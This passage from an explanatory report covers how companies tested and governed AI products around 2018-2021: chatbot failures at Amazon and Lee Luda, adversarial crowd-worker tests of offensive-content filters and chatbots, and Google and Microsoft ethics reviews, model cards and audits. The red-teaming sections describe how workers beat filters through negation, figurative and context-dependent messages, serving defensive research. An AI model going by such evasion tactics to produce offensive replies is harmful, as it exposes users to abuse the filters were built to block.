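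*'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report published in December 2018, described some of those replies. It reported that a bot had said the words in the title to a customer the previous year. People familiar with Amazon's investigation said the bot had quoted a Reddit post without the context. In *Amazon's Alexa Told Someone to Kill Your Foster Parents*, an Amazon spokesperson told Vice that bots trained on data from the internet might "accidentally ingest" something unsuitable. Other bots talked to customers about sex, and one used the usually harmless word "deeper" in a vulgar sense.

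Lists of banned words work badly against such replies. The order to kill one's foster parents contains no profanity or slur, and a list strict enough to catch "deeper" would block a lot of innocent conversation. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan et al., 2018) describes a classifier that Amazon gave the teams for the 2018 contest. Its developers first ranked internet forums by how often they contained any of about 800 offensive words. They then used a simpler model to pick out 10 million comments that were probably offensive and 10 million that probably were not, and trained the classifier on those. The classifier could learn from whole sentences, but the word list still partly determined which comments were labelled offensive in its training data. The paper acknowledges that a remark can look innocuous alone and be offensive in context.

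Amazon told Reuters that such episodes were "quite rare", given the millions of customers who had talked to the bots. That is plausible, but a rate would have been more useful. Three finalists alone held 1.7 million conversations between August and November 2018, so even a rate of one in 100,000 would have meant 17 such episodes.

One of Dastin's anonymous sources said that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had approved using customers as "guinea pigs", and that the company accepted the risk of public blunders to improve Alexa faster. Three people said Bezos had occasionally ordered staff to shut down a bot. Amazon often stopped a bot only after a customer had heard the reply. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, told Reuters, "We are mostly reacting at this stage".

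The contest also had a conventional security failure. In July 2018 Amazon discovered that a hacker in China had compromised one student bot, exposing a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of its conversations, from which users' names had been removed. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it. Testers trying to make the bot swear would have had little chance of noticing the exposed key.

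### Paying people to beat a filter

Facebook researchers turned the search for bad output into a repeatable experiment. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) cited Tay as one reason for the work and borrowed their method from a secure programming contest. They tested a filter for offensive messages, the kind that developers might place between a chatbot and its users.

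The researchers first trained a filter on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid online workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the filter would mark as safe. Offensive meant unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. Workers could score up to five points, with two attempts at each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the filter on them, and had the workers try again. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the newest one.

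| Round | Newest filter the workers faced | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained on Wikipedia comments | 4.56 |
| 2 | Retrained after round 1 | 2.56 |
| 3 | Retrained after rounds 1 and 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Retrained after rounds 1 to 3, with messages now part of a conversation | 2.89 |

In an ordinary test, the original filter had caught about 82 per cent of the offensive comments in a held-back set from Wikipedia, but the workers beat it nearly every time. A comparison group wrote offensive messages without trying to fool a filter. About 18 per cent of their messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3 per cent in each adversarial round. People trying to beat the filter relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

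Retraining made the filter harder to fool but also more likely to flag harmless comments. On the Wikipedia comments, the filter from the third round caught 86 per cent of the offensive ones, slightly more than the original, but 29 per cent of the comments it flagged were harmless, up from 15 per cent. In a chatbot, the retrained filter would interrupt more people who had done nothing wrong.

The workers' score rose again in the fourth round because they could now write messages that were offensive only in the context of a conversation. Dinan and colleagues gave the example of an encouraging reply that is harmless by itself but cruel after someone asks whether to hurt themselves. A filter that reads one message at a time cannot distinguish these cases. The best filter that also read the preceding conversation scored 66.4, compared with 59.0 without it, on a scale that combines how many offensive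 messages a filter catches with how often the messages it flags are offensive.

### Paying people to provoke a chatbot

In 2020 Xu and colleagues applied the approach to chatbots themselves. Workers chatted with a bot for 14 turns in total and tried to goad it into an offensive reply. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe and estimated what share of people would object to it. Three other workers checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Since the bots wrote about half of all messages, roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive.

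The researchers also studied the workers who tested the bots. Many began with profanity, which existing filters caught easily. When new instructions suggested open questions about sensitive subjects, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the bots wrote more. Workers became more successful later in a conversation, apparently because they had learned that bot's weaknesses, and they also improved from one conversation to the next. Those who did well at first were more likely to return. A firm that gives each employee five minutes with a chatbot will therefore underestimate how much offensive text a determined user can get it to produce.

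To compare systems, Xu and colleagues held back 180 of these conversations, had each system reply to them, and asked three people to judge each reply. BlenderBot was Facebook's own chatbot, and GPT-2 was an earlier language model from OpenAI.

| System | Acceptable replies under provocation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot before its final training on polite conversation | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot | 55.0% |
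| BlenderBot with the 2019 filter | 78.2% |
| BlenderBot with a new filter trained on the 2019 data | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a filter also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% |

The second and third rows show why ordinary tests can mislead. When provoked, the finished version of BlenderBot did no better than the early version. In friendly small talk, however, an automatic check flagged 8.1 per cent of the early version's replies and only 1.8 per cent of the finished version's, so the final training appeared to have made it much safer. Microsoft's developers could have been misled about Tay in the same way if their studies consisted mainly of friendly conversations.

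When a filter flagged a message, the bot changed the subject to something harmless. In this experiment, users did not find the filtered versions significantly less engaging. But the filter was a separate component, and Xu and colleagues warned that anyone who downloaded an openly released model could remove it. They therefore also trained models to change the subject without a filter.

A rate of 94.4 per cent still leaves about one bad reply in 18. If a user found seven openings as difficult as those in the test, and the replies were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply would be about a third. Most users will never try, but on Twitter one bad reply would have been enough for someone to take a screenshot.

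The result may also overstate how well the best filter works, because its training data and the test came from the same exercise, as Xu and colleagues acknowledged. The test conversations were also fixed, so nobody was looking for weaknesses in the new system. In the 2019 experiment, workers facing the improved filter after the first retraining still scored about half of the available points, which suggests how much this matters. A firm using this kind of test to decide whether to release a product would need fresh attacks on each new version. Facebook's researchers set no pass mark and described no launch decision that depended on the results, but developers of frontier models later built on the same basic design.

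### Google keeps Meena private

In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations. Adiwardana and Luong announced at the same time that Google would not release a demonstration yet because of the challenges of safety and bias.

In the published evaluation, workers held about 100 friendly conversations with each chatbot, all beginning with "Hi!", and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. Meena averaged 79 per cent on the two measures, against 86 per cent for people. The workers did not score harmfulness, so a cruel reply could have earned full marks if it was coherent and relevant. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the accompanying paper, reports that the version they rated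 had a filter to remove potentially sensitive or toxic replies.

The team behind Meena wanted at least a limited release. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business, draws partly on Gaurav Nemade, a product manager for the chatbot until 2020. Nemade said Google's leaders refused the release because Meena did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI Principles. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. Some employees had worried about such programs since Tay.

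Google's refusal to release Meena is one of the few documented cases from the period in which a firm withheld a chatbot on safety grounds. It is hard to judge as an example of testing because Google published neither a rate of harmful replies nor a threshold that Meena had failed to meet. The refusal also set Google back. Two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, and Google was still preparing its public chatbot, Bard, months after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The public record doesn't show whether the reviewers prevented another Tay or held back a product that a good filter would have made acceptable.

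### Lee Luda

On 23 December 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It reportedly attracted about 750,000 users in less than three weeks. Some users shared ways to draw it into sexual conversations, and screenshots showed it making hostile remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service in January 2021.

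Almost every element of the Luda case had a precedent. Like Tay, Luda had the persona of a young woman and was released to a large public at once, and hostile users shared techniques. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wrote that the company had expected harassment and had blocked certain keywords. Amazon and Facebook had already publicly described the limits of keyword blocking. Luda also chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by real people, so it could repeat out of context a remark that had made sense between two friends, much as Amazon's bot had repeated a Reddit post.

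Scatter Lab built its chatbot Luda using sentences from private messages that people had uploaded to its other apps, including one that analysed their relationships. Some of Luda's replies appeared to contain real names and addresses. Paid testers trying to provoke the bot would probably have found its hateful remarks, and perhaps a few of the names, but they could not have determined whether Scatter Lab was entitled to use the messages. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator decided that the company had not obtained proper consent and fined it about 103 million won.

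## Ethics committees and company principles reviews

By 2018 Microsoft, Google and IBM had set up committees for questions that tests cannot settle, such as whether to sell face recognition to the police. In a principles review, a committee assesses a project against the company's published ethical principles.

### What Google promised

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. That year more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to recognise objects in military drone footage, and dozens resigned, according to VentureBeat (2019). The principles set seven objectives, such as benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. They also list four kinds of technology Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights, and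 anything likely to cause overall harm.

Most of Google's principles need interpretation. When a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which required estimating both. The principles can also conflict. Google gave the example of collecting as little personal data as possible while making sure that a product is fair to every group. Fairness is hard to check without knowing who belongs to which group.

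### How a review ran

Any Google employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. A central team also looked through planned projects and customer deals and selected the riskier ones. The team included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists and started with about half a dozen full-time staff, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021).

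The reviewers identified which principles a project touched. They estimated how likely, severe and widespread its best and worst outcomes might be, and looked for earlier decisions on similar projects. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares this use of precedent to case law. Reviewers also consulted colleagues who specialised in privacy, security or fairness, and sometimes outside experts. They could ask for technical tests, such as those using Fairness Indicators, Google's tool for comparing errors between groups.

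Next, the reviewers and the project team worked out changes to reduce the risks. Once senior staff approved the changes, they became part of the product's development plan. The central team decided how to proceed, or passed the case to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives, if it was especially difficult or affected several products. The council could order major changes or stop the project, so any project that entered the process had to pass the review before launch. The decision could serve as a precedent for later reviews.

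Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, added two committees of its own. One reviewed products in development and the other reviewed custom work that customers had asked for.

By December 2018, six months after it published its AI principles, Google had carried out more than 100 reviews. Most of the projects already complied. Google modified some, including research on reading speech from video, and held back "a small number". Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* reported "hundreds" of reviews over the year, and the company reported hundreds more in 2020. These figures include reviews of research papers and sales, and Google did not say how many reviews ended in refusal.

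A hundred reviews in six months is about four a week for the whole company. In 2016, Google launched about 32 changes a week to its search engine alone. Many of those changes were too small to raise an ethical question, but most launches must have gone ahead without a principles review.

### Face recognition: one product withheld, one restricted

In 2018 Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose face recognition API, an interface that would have let other organisations' software identify people in photographs. The executive council agreed and advised the Cloud team to concentrate on narrow uses. Google said it had to work through "important technology and policy questions" before offering the API. It later described itself as the first major company to make this choice. Amazon was already supplying its own face recognition service, Rekognition, to police in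 Orlando, Florida, and to a sheriff's office in Oregon.

The council's advice led to a tool that recognises celebrities so that film and television companies can search their archives. Google commissioned BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess the tool during development. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) sets out the risks it found and how Google intended to address them.

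| Risk | Limit that Google planned |
|---|---|
| Nobody agrees on who counts as a celebrity, and a database might include children | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting public attention |
| Celebrities may not have agreed to inclusion | Let them opt out |
| Some footage, such as security camera recordings, is riskier than mainstream film | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has consent to use |
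| Customers might use the tool for surveillance or censorship | Approve each customer, which must work in media, entertainment or sport and declare an acceptable use |

Google later reported that the product team had adopted BSR's recommendations. The company also barred customers from adding faces to the database, even for private use. Without this rule, a customer could have uploaded a photo of an activist or a former employee and searched for that person.

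The restrictions relied partly on trust, because Google could see little of what customers did with the tool. BSR therefore recommended regular conversations with customers about real uses and possible misuse. It also warned that a competitor without such controls could serve the customers Google turned away. Google paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not examine the tool's accuracy, including whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. A separate review covered accuracy.

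### Synthetic voices and a camera at home

One early review concerned a research paper on a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from relatively little data. The system could help people who had lost their voices through illness or surgery, but it could also help impostors or defeat a lock that opens to its owner's voice.

The reviewers allowed publication because the system needed better recordings of a person than a fraudster could take from the internet, and because listeners could still distinguish its output from the real speaker's voice. They decided against releasing the code or the models. Several later text-to-speech projects reached the executive council, which set a company-wide rule. Products could use the technology with users' consent and with privacy and security measures on the device, but Google would not make the models public.

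The argument for publishing the paper was a poor precedent for later systems because it depended on weaknesses that further research was likely to remove. The case for withholding the models was more durable because a company can change or withdraw a service it runs, but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Reviewers made the same split in 2020, when they let a Google researcher publish a paper on how to evade software that detects faked images but withheld the model used in the research.

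Face Match, a feature of Google's Nest Hub Max, shows how a review might affect a product that goes ahead. The device's camera recognises members of the household so that each person sees their own calendar and reminders. Google was mainly concerned that people would find this intrusive. It left the feature off by default, let users delete their face data, and designed the device to match faces without sending images to Google after the initial set-up.

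These are sensible protections, but Google did not say which of them the reviewers had asked for. The Nest team might have included them all anyway. Google was more specific about how the review affected Cloud AI Hub, a site where organisations could share machine learning components. Google could not check everything that outsiders might upload, and during the review, before the site launched, the team developed a plan for community ratings, guidance and removing harmful material.

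### Refusals that cost money

Google's decisions on credit scoring are the strongest evidence that its reviewers could overrule commercial interests. Google Cloud expected the market to be worth billions of dollars a year, according to a Reuters report that Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Its product committee nevertheless decided in 2019 not to build a product that assessed people's creditworthiness, and confirmed the decision in mid-2020. That September a financial firm asked for a custom system, and in October the committee that reviewed deals voted unanimously against it.

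The committee reasoned that the system would learn from past lending and could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other groups. It then told sales staff to turn down all such deals until Google could address the problem. Google still hoped to enter the market eventually.

A review process that concentrates on new projects can leave older products unexamined for years. In 2020, Google's executive council held back new emotion recognition services, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. That reasoning, if sound, applied equally to a service Google had offered since 2015, which labeled photographs of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. The Cloud committee did not place that service under review until 2021.

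### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft gave its employees more definite rules about what to send for review. It founded a committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", in 2016. The following year one of Aether's working groups proposed criteria for what it called sensitive uses. According to Horvitz, in *Aether Committee*, a project needed special review if its use or misuse had a significant probability of:

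- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury;
- seriously affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, including access to credit, work, housing or health care;
- restricting human rights, such as privacy or freedom of assembly.

A Microsoft employee who recognised such a case reported it through a central system. A "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague trained in the company's policies, then gathered the facts and looked for a precedent. Difficult cases went to Aether's sensitive uses group and sometimes to the full committee. *Our approach to responsible AI* describes Aether's role as advisory, and the company's senior leaders decided novel cases with a large potential impact. In 2019 a new Office of Responsible AI took over running the process.

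Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency's request to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, check prisoners in, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. Aether's working group opposed the use at traffic stops because the technology was not good enough in uncontrolled conditions and mistakes could lead to wrongful arrests. It supported a trial inside prisons, provided that people stayed in control, staff received training, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending the system.

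Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described similar decisions in April 2019, according to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*. Microsoft had refused to put face recognition in a Californian police force's cars and body cameras. Smith said the system would have led officers to hold innocent women and minorities disproportionately often. The company had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House rated "not free", but had agreed to supply an American prison. It would not name the customers it had turned down.

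Microsoft has given different accounts of how the police project ended. Microsoft (2021) wrote that it had turned down the Californian deal, but in its training material the company says that the agency dropped the traffic stops after Microsoft explained its concerns. The two accounts probably describe the same case. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether the review led Microsoft to refuse the sale or led the agency to change its plans.

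Like Google, Microsoft approved synthetic voices under restrictions. For more than two years, its sensitive uses panel debated software that could copy a voice from a short sample, before Microsoft fully released it in February 2021. Microsoft required proof that the speaker had consented, and a trained team had to approve each purchase.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced further limits in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. New customers had to apply to use face recognition, and existing ones had a year to obtain approval. Microsoft also retired features that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph, but kept them for some accessibility tools, such as its app Seeing AI. It noted that experts do not agree on what emotions are and that customers could use such guesses to stereotype people or deny them services.

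By 2018 Microsoft had almost closed the gap in error rates that Gender Shades found in its gender classification feature, but it withdrew the feature from general sale in 2022. Improving accuracy had not resolved whether strangers should use software to guess people's gender.

Microsoft handled more than 200 sensitive-use reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, or about 11 a month. In the year to June 2026 it handled more than 450, or about 38 a month, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The report gives a total of over 1,900 since 2019 and describes much the same criteria as in 2017. None of these figures shows how many reviews ended in refusal.

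### IBM, Amazon and Facebook

IBM had an AI Ethics Board of about 20 department leaders. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM for face recognition that could spot fevers and masks. Euronews reported that the board declined because staff could check people by hand, which would intrude less on their privacy.

There seems to be no comparable public record from these years of an Amazon or Facebook committee that reviewed AI products against published principles and could stop them. Facebook's 2014 panel reviewed research, and its Fairness Flow tool measured errors but did not assess whether a product should exist. When the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's face recognition service had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots, Amazon defended the service and disputed the test's accuracy.

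In June 2020 Amazon barred the police from using its face recognition service for a year. IBM had said earlier that week that it would stop selling face recognition, and a day after Amazon's announcement Microsoft promised not to sell it to US police until a national law governed its use (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The three companies had very different review arrangements but acted in the same week, so public pressure probably mattered more than any committee's deliberations.

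### Projects that nobody sent for review

A principles review can stop only the projects that reach it. At Google, someone had to request a review or the central team had to notice the project. People already worried about a project's ethics are the most likely to request one. A team that sees no problem has no reason to, and one Google speech team was sure its system could not be biased. Microsoft's criteria reduced this problem, but an employee still had to recognise that a project met them.

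Both companies were able to make a review compulsory. Google's Privacy Advisory Council reviewed all projects for privacy concerns. The federal order of 2011 covered privacy, but no regulator had required anything similar for the AI Principles. In 2021, however, the executive council made a full principles review compulsory before Google launched any large language model.

A Microsoft executive said in March 2019 that the company would add an ethics review to its standard product checklist. That autumn, Microsoft piloted the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in ten engineering groups and two teams that dealt with customers. Some of them struggled with the standard's open-ended questions. The second version required teams to check every system they built against the definition of a sensitive use, report any match, and repeat the check at least once a year.

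The clearest known omission from Google's reviews was Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China. When Google announced its first 100 reviews in December 2018, a spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Dragonfly had not gone through the process. Google did not explain why. It may have regarded the project as search rather than AI, or started it before the process existed. But a search engine that hides political information and records what people look for raises obvious questions under Google's principles on human rights and surveillance.

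According to press reports, Dragonfly's leaders had also bypassed normal procedures and kept legal and security staff out of discussions. Any employee could request a principles review, but employees who did not know about the project could not request one for it. The new ethics process had no chance to stop the project, but The Intercept reported that privacy concerns about the data it used would probably do so.

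### An outside council that lasted nine days

Google had promised in December 2018 to add outside experts to its internal reviewers. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced a panel of eight, including Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The panel was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and publish a summary of what it had learned.

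Opposition formed at once, and by 1 April almost a thousand people, including Google staff and academics, had signed a letter opposing the choice of members, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Much of the anger was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 employees eventually petitioned for her removal, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not "function as we wanted" in the current environment.

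The dispute was about who should advise Google, but the council's powers were also a problem, because nothing in the announced plan let it block a launch or obliged Google to follow its advice. Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, said that an ethics board is not enough without "an institutional framework to provide for accountability", as quoted in Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019). He used the term "ethics-washing" for companies' superficial efforts to impress the public or avoid regulation.

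Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. In 2020 it began quarterly meetings with academics and leaders of community groups, and it continued to commission assessments such as BSR's. In both arrangements, Google chose whom to ask and what to ask them about.

### What the firms could show

The companies argue that internal reviewers can see a project early, when it is easier to change, and can build on past decisions. Google's credit decisions fit this argument. Reviewers discussed the subject several times and turned individual refusals into a general rule, so sales staff no longer had to argue each deal separately. Google similarly moved from a broad refusal on face recognition to a narrow product. An outside critic would probably have heard of the celebrity tool only after Google had built it, whereas BSR could influence who was allowed to buy it.

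Internal reviewers could also see unreleased products and confidential deals that no firm would readily show to outsiders, but this confidentiality made their work hard to judge. Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions with such broad consequences on their own. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought company committees might be the best solution if they were transparent and independent, but did not consider this realistic.

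Outsiders could see that Google did not sell a general face recognition API, read BSR's summary, and check the terms on which Google offered the celebrity tool. They could not read minutes, compare approved projects with rejected ones, or find out how often executives overruled their advisers. Google did not tell Business Insider which executives served on its review groups. It is also unclear how many people reviewed deals. Reuters reported that the committee that rejected the credit deal had about 20 members, while Google's update later that year described a deal committee of four senior executives, all of whom had to agree.

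Google and Microsoft also chose which cases to publish, and they described those in which the process appeared to work. Reviews did not have to produce the chain of documents required by SMACTR, the internal audit procedure that Google staff and others proposed in 2020, so a later investigator might have little to examine. Companies could also shrink their ethics teams whenever they liked, and Microsoft and Amazon had done so by March 2023, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023).

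## Model cards and internal audits

Principles reviews left outsiders little to inspect. Two proposals, one for model cards in 2018 and one for internal audits in 2020, could have given them more. An internal audit is a documented check, by staff outside the product team, of whether a system meets the company's stated standards. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team, helped write both proposals, and by the end of February 2021 neither worked at the company.

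### What a model card contains

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to release each model with a one- or two-page record divided into nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version it is and where to send questions |
| Intended use | What the model is for, and uses it does not suit |
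| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions, such as lighting, that may affect results |
| Metrics | Which errors the developer measured, and why |
| Evaluation data | Which examples the developer tested the model on |
| Training data | The same for training, or at least the mix of groups if the data is secret |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
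| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, and further tests needed |

Gebru and others had already proposed datasheets for datasets, which record what a dataset contains and how it was collected. They modelled these on the component sheets Gebru had used as an engineer at Apple. IBM's FactSheets describe a whole AI service, which may combine many models, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

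*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) points out that before model cards, developers mainly compared models by their scores on a whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results reported by group because companies kept learning about unequal errors from the people affected by them. They compared this with car safety, where crash tests included dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

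"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommended reporting test results for combinations of groups as well as for single groups, and described a 1976 lawsuit to explain why. Judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

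### What a reader can check

One of the two sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card gives several error rates by age and gender, including the false discovery rate, which is the share of faces labelled "smiling" that are not smiling. This rate was much higher for older men than for other groups.

A reader needs the other error rates to interpret that result. Suppose a detector wrongly labels 10 per cent of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10 per cent of smiles, whatever the group. If 500 of 1,000 people in one group are smiling, it labels 450 of them and 50 unsmiling people as smiling, so 10 per cent of its "smiling" labels are wrong. This share is the false discovery rate. If only 200 of 1,000 people in another group are smiling, it labels 180 of them and 80 unsmiling people as smiling, and the rate is 31 per cent. The detector recognises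 both groups' expressions equally well, but its "smiling" label is much less reliable for the group that smiles less.

The other card compares two versions of a Google classifier for abusive comments. The earlier version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues thought the team might have found the fault sooner if every launch had required a card.

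Anyone with access to a model and its test data can rerun the tests behind the published figures. Readers can also check which groups are missing from the results, and the smile card states that it has none by race or skin type. But they cannot inspect secret training data, or find out whether a developer tested another group and left out a bad result. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and thought it unlikely that standard formats would soon prevent misleading cards. They also intended cards to accompany models that had already passed a careful review, so a card records the launch decision too late to stop it.

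### SMACTR, an audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues designed an audit procedure that uses model cards as part of its evidence. They named it SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact (document) collection, testing and reflection.

| Stage | What the product and engineering teams provide | What the auditors produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and the principles that apply | An ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment |
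| Mapping | Existing design records and interviews | A map of who is involved and a report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Model cards and datasheets | A checklist of the documents they need |
| Testing | Access to the system | Test results and a chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | A plan for fixing problems, written jointly with the auditors | A summary report |

Auditors use failure modes and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace, to decide what to test. They list the foreseeable ways a product could fail and the effects of each, drawing on interviews, documents and known problems with similar systems. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for ethical risks in large AI products.

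The auditors begin this list of risks during mapping and rank them again after testing. They estimate a failure's likelihood from how often it occurred when they tried to provoke it, and its severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. They then use both estimates to rate each risk high, mid or low. The paper gives no formula for combining the two, so auditors have to judge whether a rare but serious failure, such as a leak of face data, matters more than a common but mild one, such as a missed smile.

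### The smile detector

Raji and colleagues illustrated an audit with an invented client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., which wants photo booths that take a picture when a customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors ask what the booth is for and whom it could harm. The worst outcome seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer.

Mapping identifies the customers the photo booth might fail. They include some autistic people, whose expressions may differ, people from cultures with other customs about smiling in photographs, and anyone who wants a different sort of picture. An ordinary accuracy test would count no error when the detector ignores a person who is not smiling, even though that person gets no photograph.

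The auditors then collect the smile detector's model card and a datasheet for the celebrity photographs used in training. They see from the card that customers might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet shows that only 22 per cent of the people pictured are over 45.

The auditors test the detector with images designed to confuse it. They conclude that it works less well for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with the company's principle of fairness. They also identify a privacy risk, because the booth processes faces.

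At the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers might decide to retrain the model on more varied photographs, leave the automatic shutter off by default, and explain on screen how the booth handles face data. The company could then approve the product. More photographs of older people may reduce errors on older faces, but they don't help a customer who doesn't smile, who benefits instead from having the automatic shutter off.

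A second client wants software to screen for child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death, and a false alarm could separate a family. In this case, the company might delay or cancel the project.

The consultancy and both of its clients are hypothetical, so the paper explains how to run an audit but provides no evidence that one would have caught a fault in a real product. Raji and colleagues also left open which systems a company should audit, and how similar the error rates for different groups must be for a product to pass. A firm could follow every step and still audit only its least risky products. The auditors' findings go to the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch.

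### Adoption to the end of 2020

Most public evidence of adoption concerns model cards. Mitchell's team promoted them within Google, and the cloud division adopted them. In the year before its 2020 progress update, Google published prototype cards for two features of Cloud Vision, its image analysis service for other organisations.

Google's *Face Detection* card covers a model that finds faces but does not identify them. It warns that the model may miss faces that are blurred, badly lit, partly hidden or turned away. Google reported gaps of under 3 per cent in how often the model found faces of different perceived skin tones, genders and ages, and called these "relatively small". It also wrote that results varied "significantly" with face size, although the chart shows a range of only 91 to 94 per cent. Google published the numbers, offered the underlying data for download and let people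 try their own photographs, so readers can judge such wording for themselves. The card's summary does not mention combinations such as darker-skinned women, the group that fared worst in Gender Shades.

Google's *Object Detection* card shows how much a score can depend on the test. The model averaged 0.43 out of 1 on a public collection of images and 0.34 on Google's collection of about 5,000 pictures of consumer products. It did well on cars and animals but poorly on toys and food. Outsiders could try to reproduce only the higher score, because the product pictures were internal.

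Google released a toolkit in July 2020 to reduce the work of writing model cards. Fang and Miao (2020) explained in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* that it could automatically fill in performance figures and the mix of examples in the data. People still had to write the sections on intended use, limits and ethics, which require the most judgement. By then another Google team, MediaPipe, had written cards for all its open-source image models.

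Google listed OpenAI, Salesforce and the non-profit Partnership on AI as outside adopters of model cards. It did not say what share of its own models had cards. The two Cloud Vision prototypes covered components for developers, not the systems that ranked videos or search results.

Model cards later became common on sites where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation. *EvalCards* (2025) pointed out that the original template has a section on ethics but no dedicated place for safety evaluations, which are central to reports on today's general-purpose models.

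### Can employees audit their employer?

The company pays its internal auditors, who share its interest in a successful launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledged this conflict of interest and warned that audits could become "acts of reputation management". But they argued that outsiders can usually test only a finished product's outputs. Employees can also examine training data and unfinished models, interview the engineers, and recommend changes before anyone is harmed.

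Raji and colleagues also expected a fixed, documented procedure to make the findings harder to dismiss. They cited surveys suggesting that companies are more willing to accept a tax audit and pay in full when the auditors follow an established method. The comparison is imperfect because internal auditors, unlike tax authorities, cannot penalise a company that ignores them. Raji and colleagues wanted the documents to help outside auditors too. They did not claim that internal audits were enough, and noted that industries with successful internal audits also have other required checks.

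### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

In autumn 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues inside and outside Google wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn from huge collections of text. Google already used such a model in its search engine. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the paper discussed the models' energy use, training data too large to check for abusive language, and fluent text that could mislead people.

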